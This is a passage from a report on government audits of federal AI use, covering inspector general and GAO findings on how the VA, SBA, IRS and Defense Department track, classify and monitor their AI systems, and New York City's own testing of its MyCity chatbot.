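The inspector general also found that VA's system for reporting patient-safety problems had no category for AI. Staff could report a dangerous note, but nobody could easily count how many such notes came from a chatbot. The planned fixes are due in April 2027, and Bureaucracy Times reports that VA assigned them to officials who have since left.

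The Small Business Administration was among the agencies that reported no high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general called for an AI oversight board and better classification of such uses, according to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. If an agency wrongly reports no high-impact uses, it has no monitoring questions to answer, so its inventory looks complete.

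The inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found that the agency inconsistently tracked how it evaluates data-quality checks for high-impact models, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS has hundreds of AI uses and hadn't yet assessed the risks of some of them. The whole Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, had listed only 129 uses in the 2025 inventory. Growth since then or different ways of counting could explain the difference.

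The Defense Department publishes no inventory of its AI uses, so outsiders depend on auditors for information about them. In a survey reported in October 2026, GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, and four said that none of the system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Ten selected cases can't show how common these problems are across the department, but the "unsure" answers are believable because respondents gain nothing by admitting uncertainty to an auditor.

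Most of these findings concern labels, records and procedures, which auditors can check without testing the AI system. New York City's auditors, however, questioned the MyCity chatbot themselves and recalculated its accuracy. With 300 questions, a week's logs and someone who knows the benefits rules, an inspector general could do the same for a benefits assistant.
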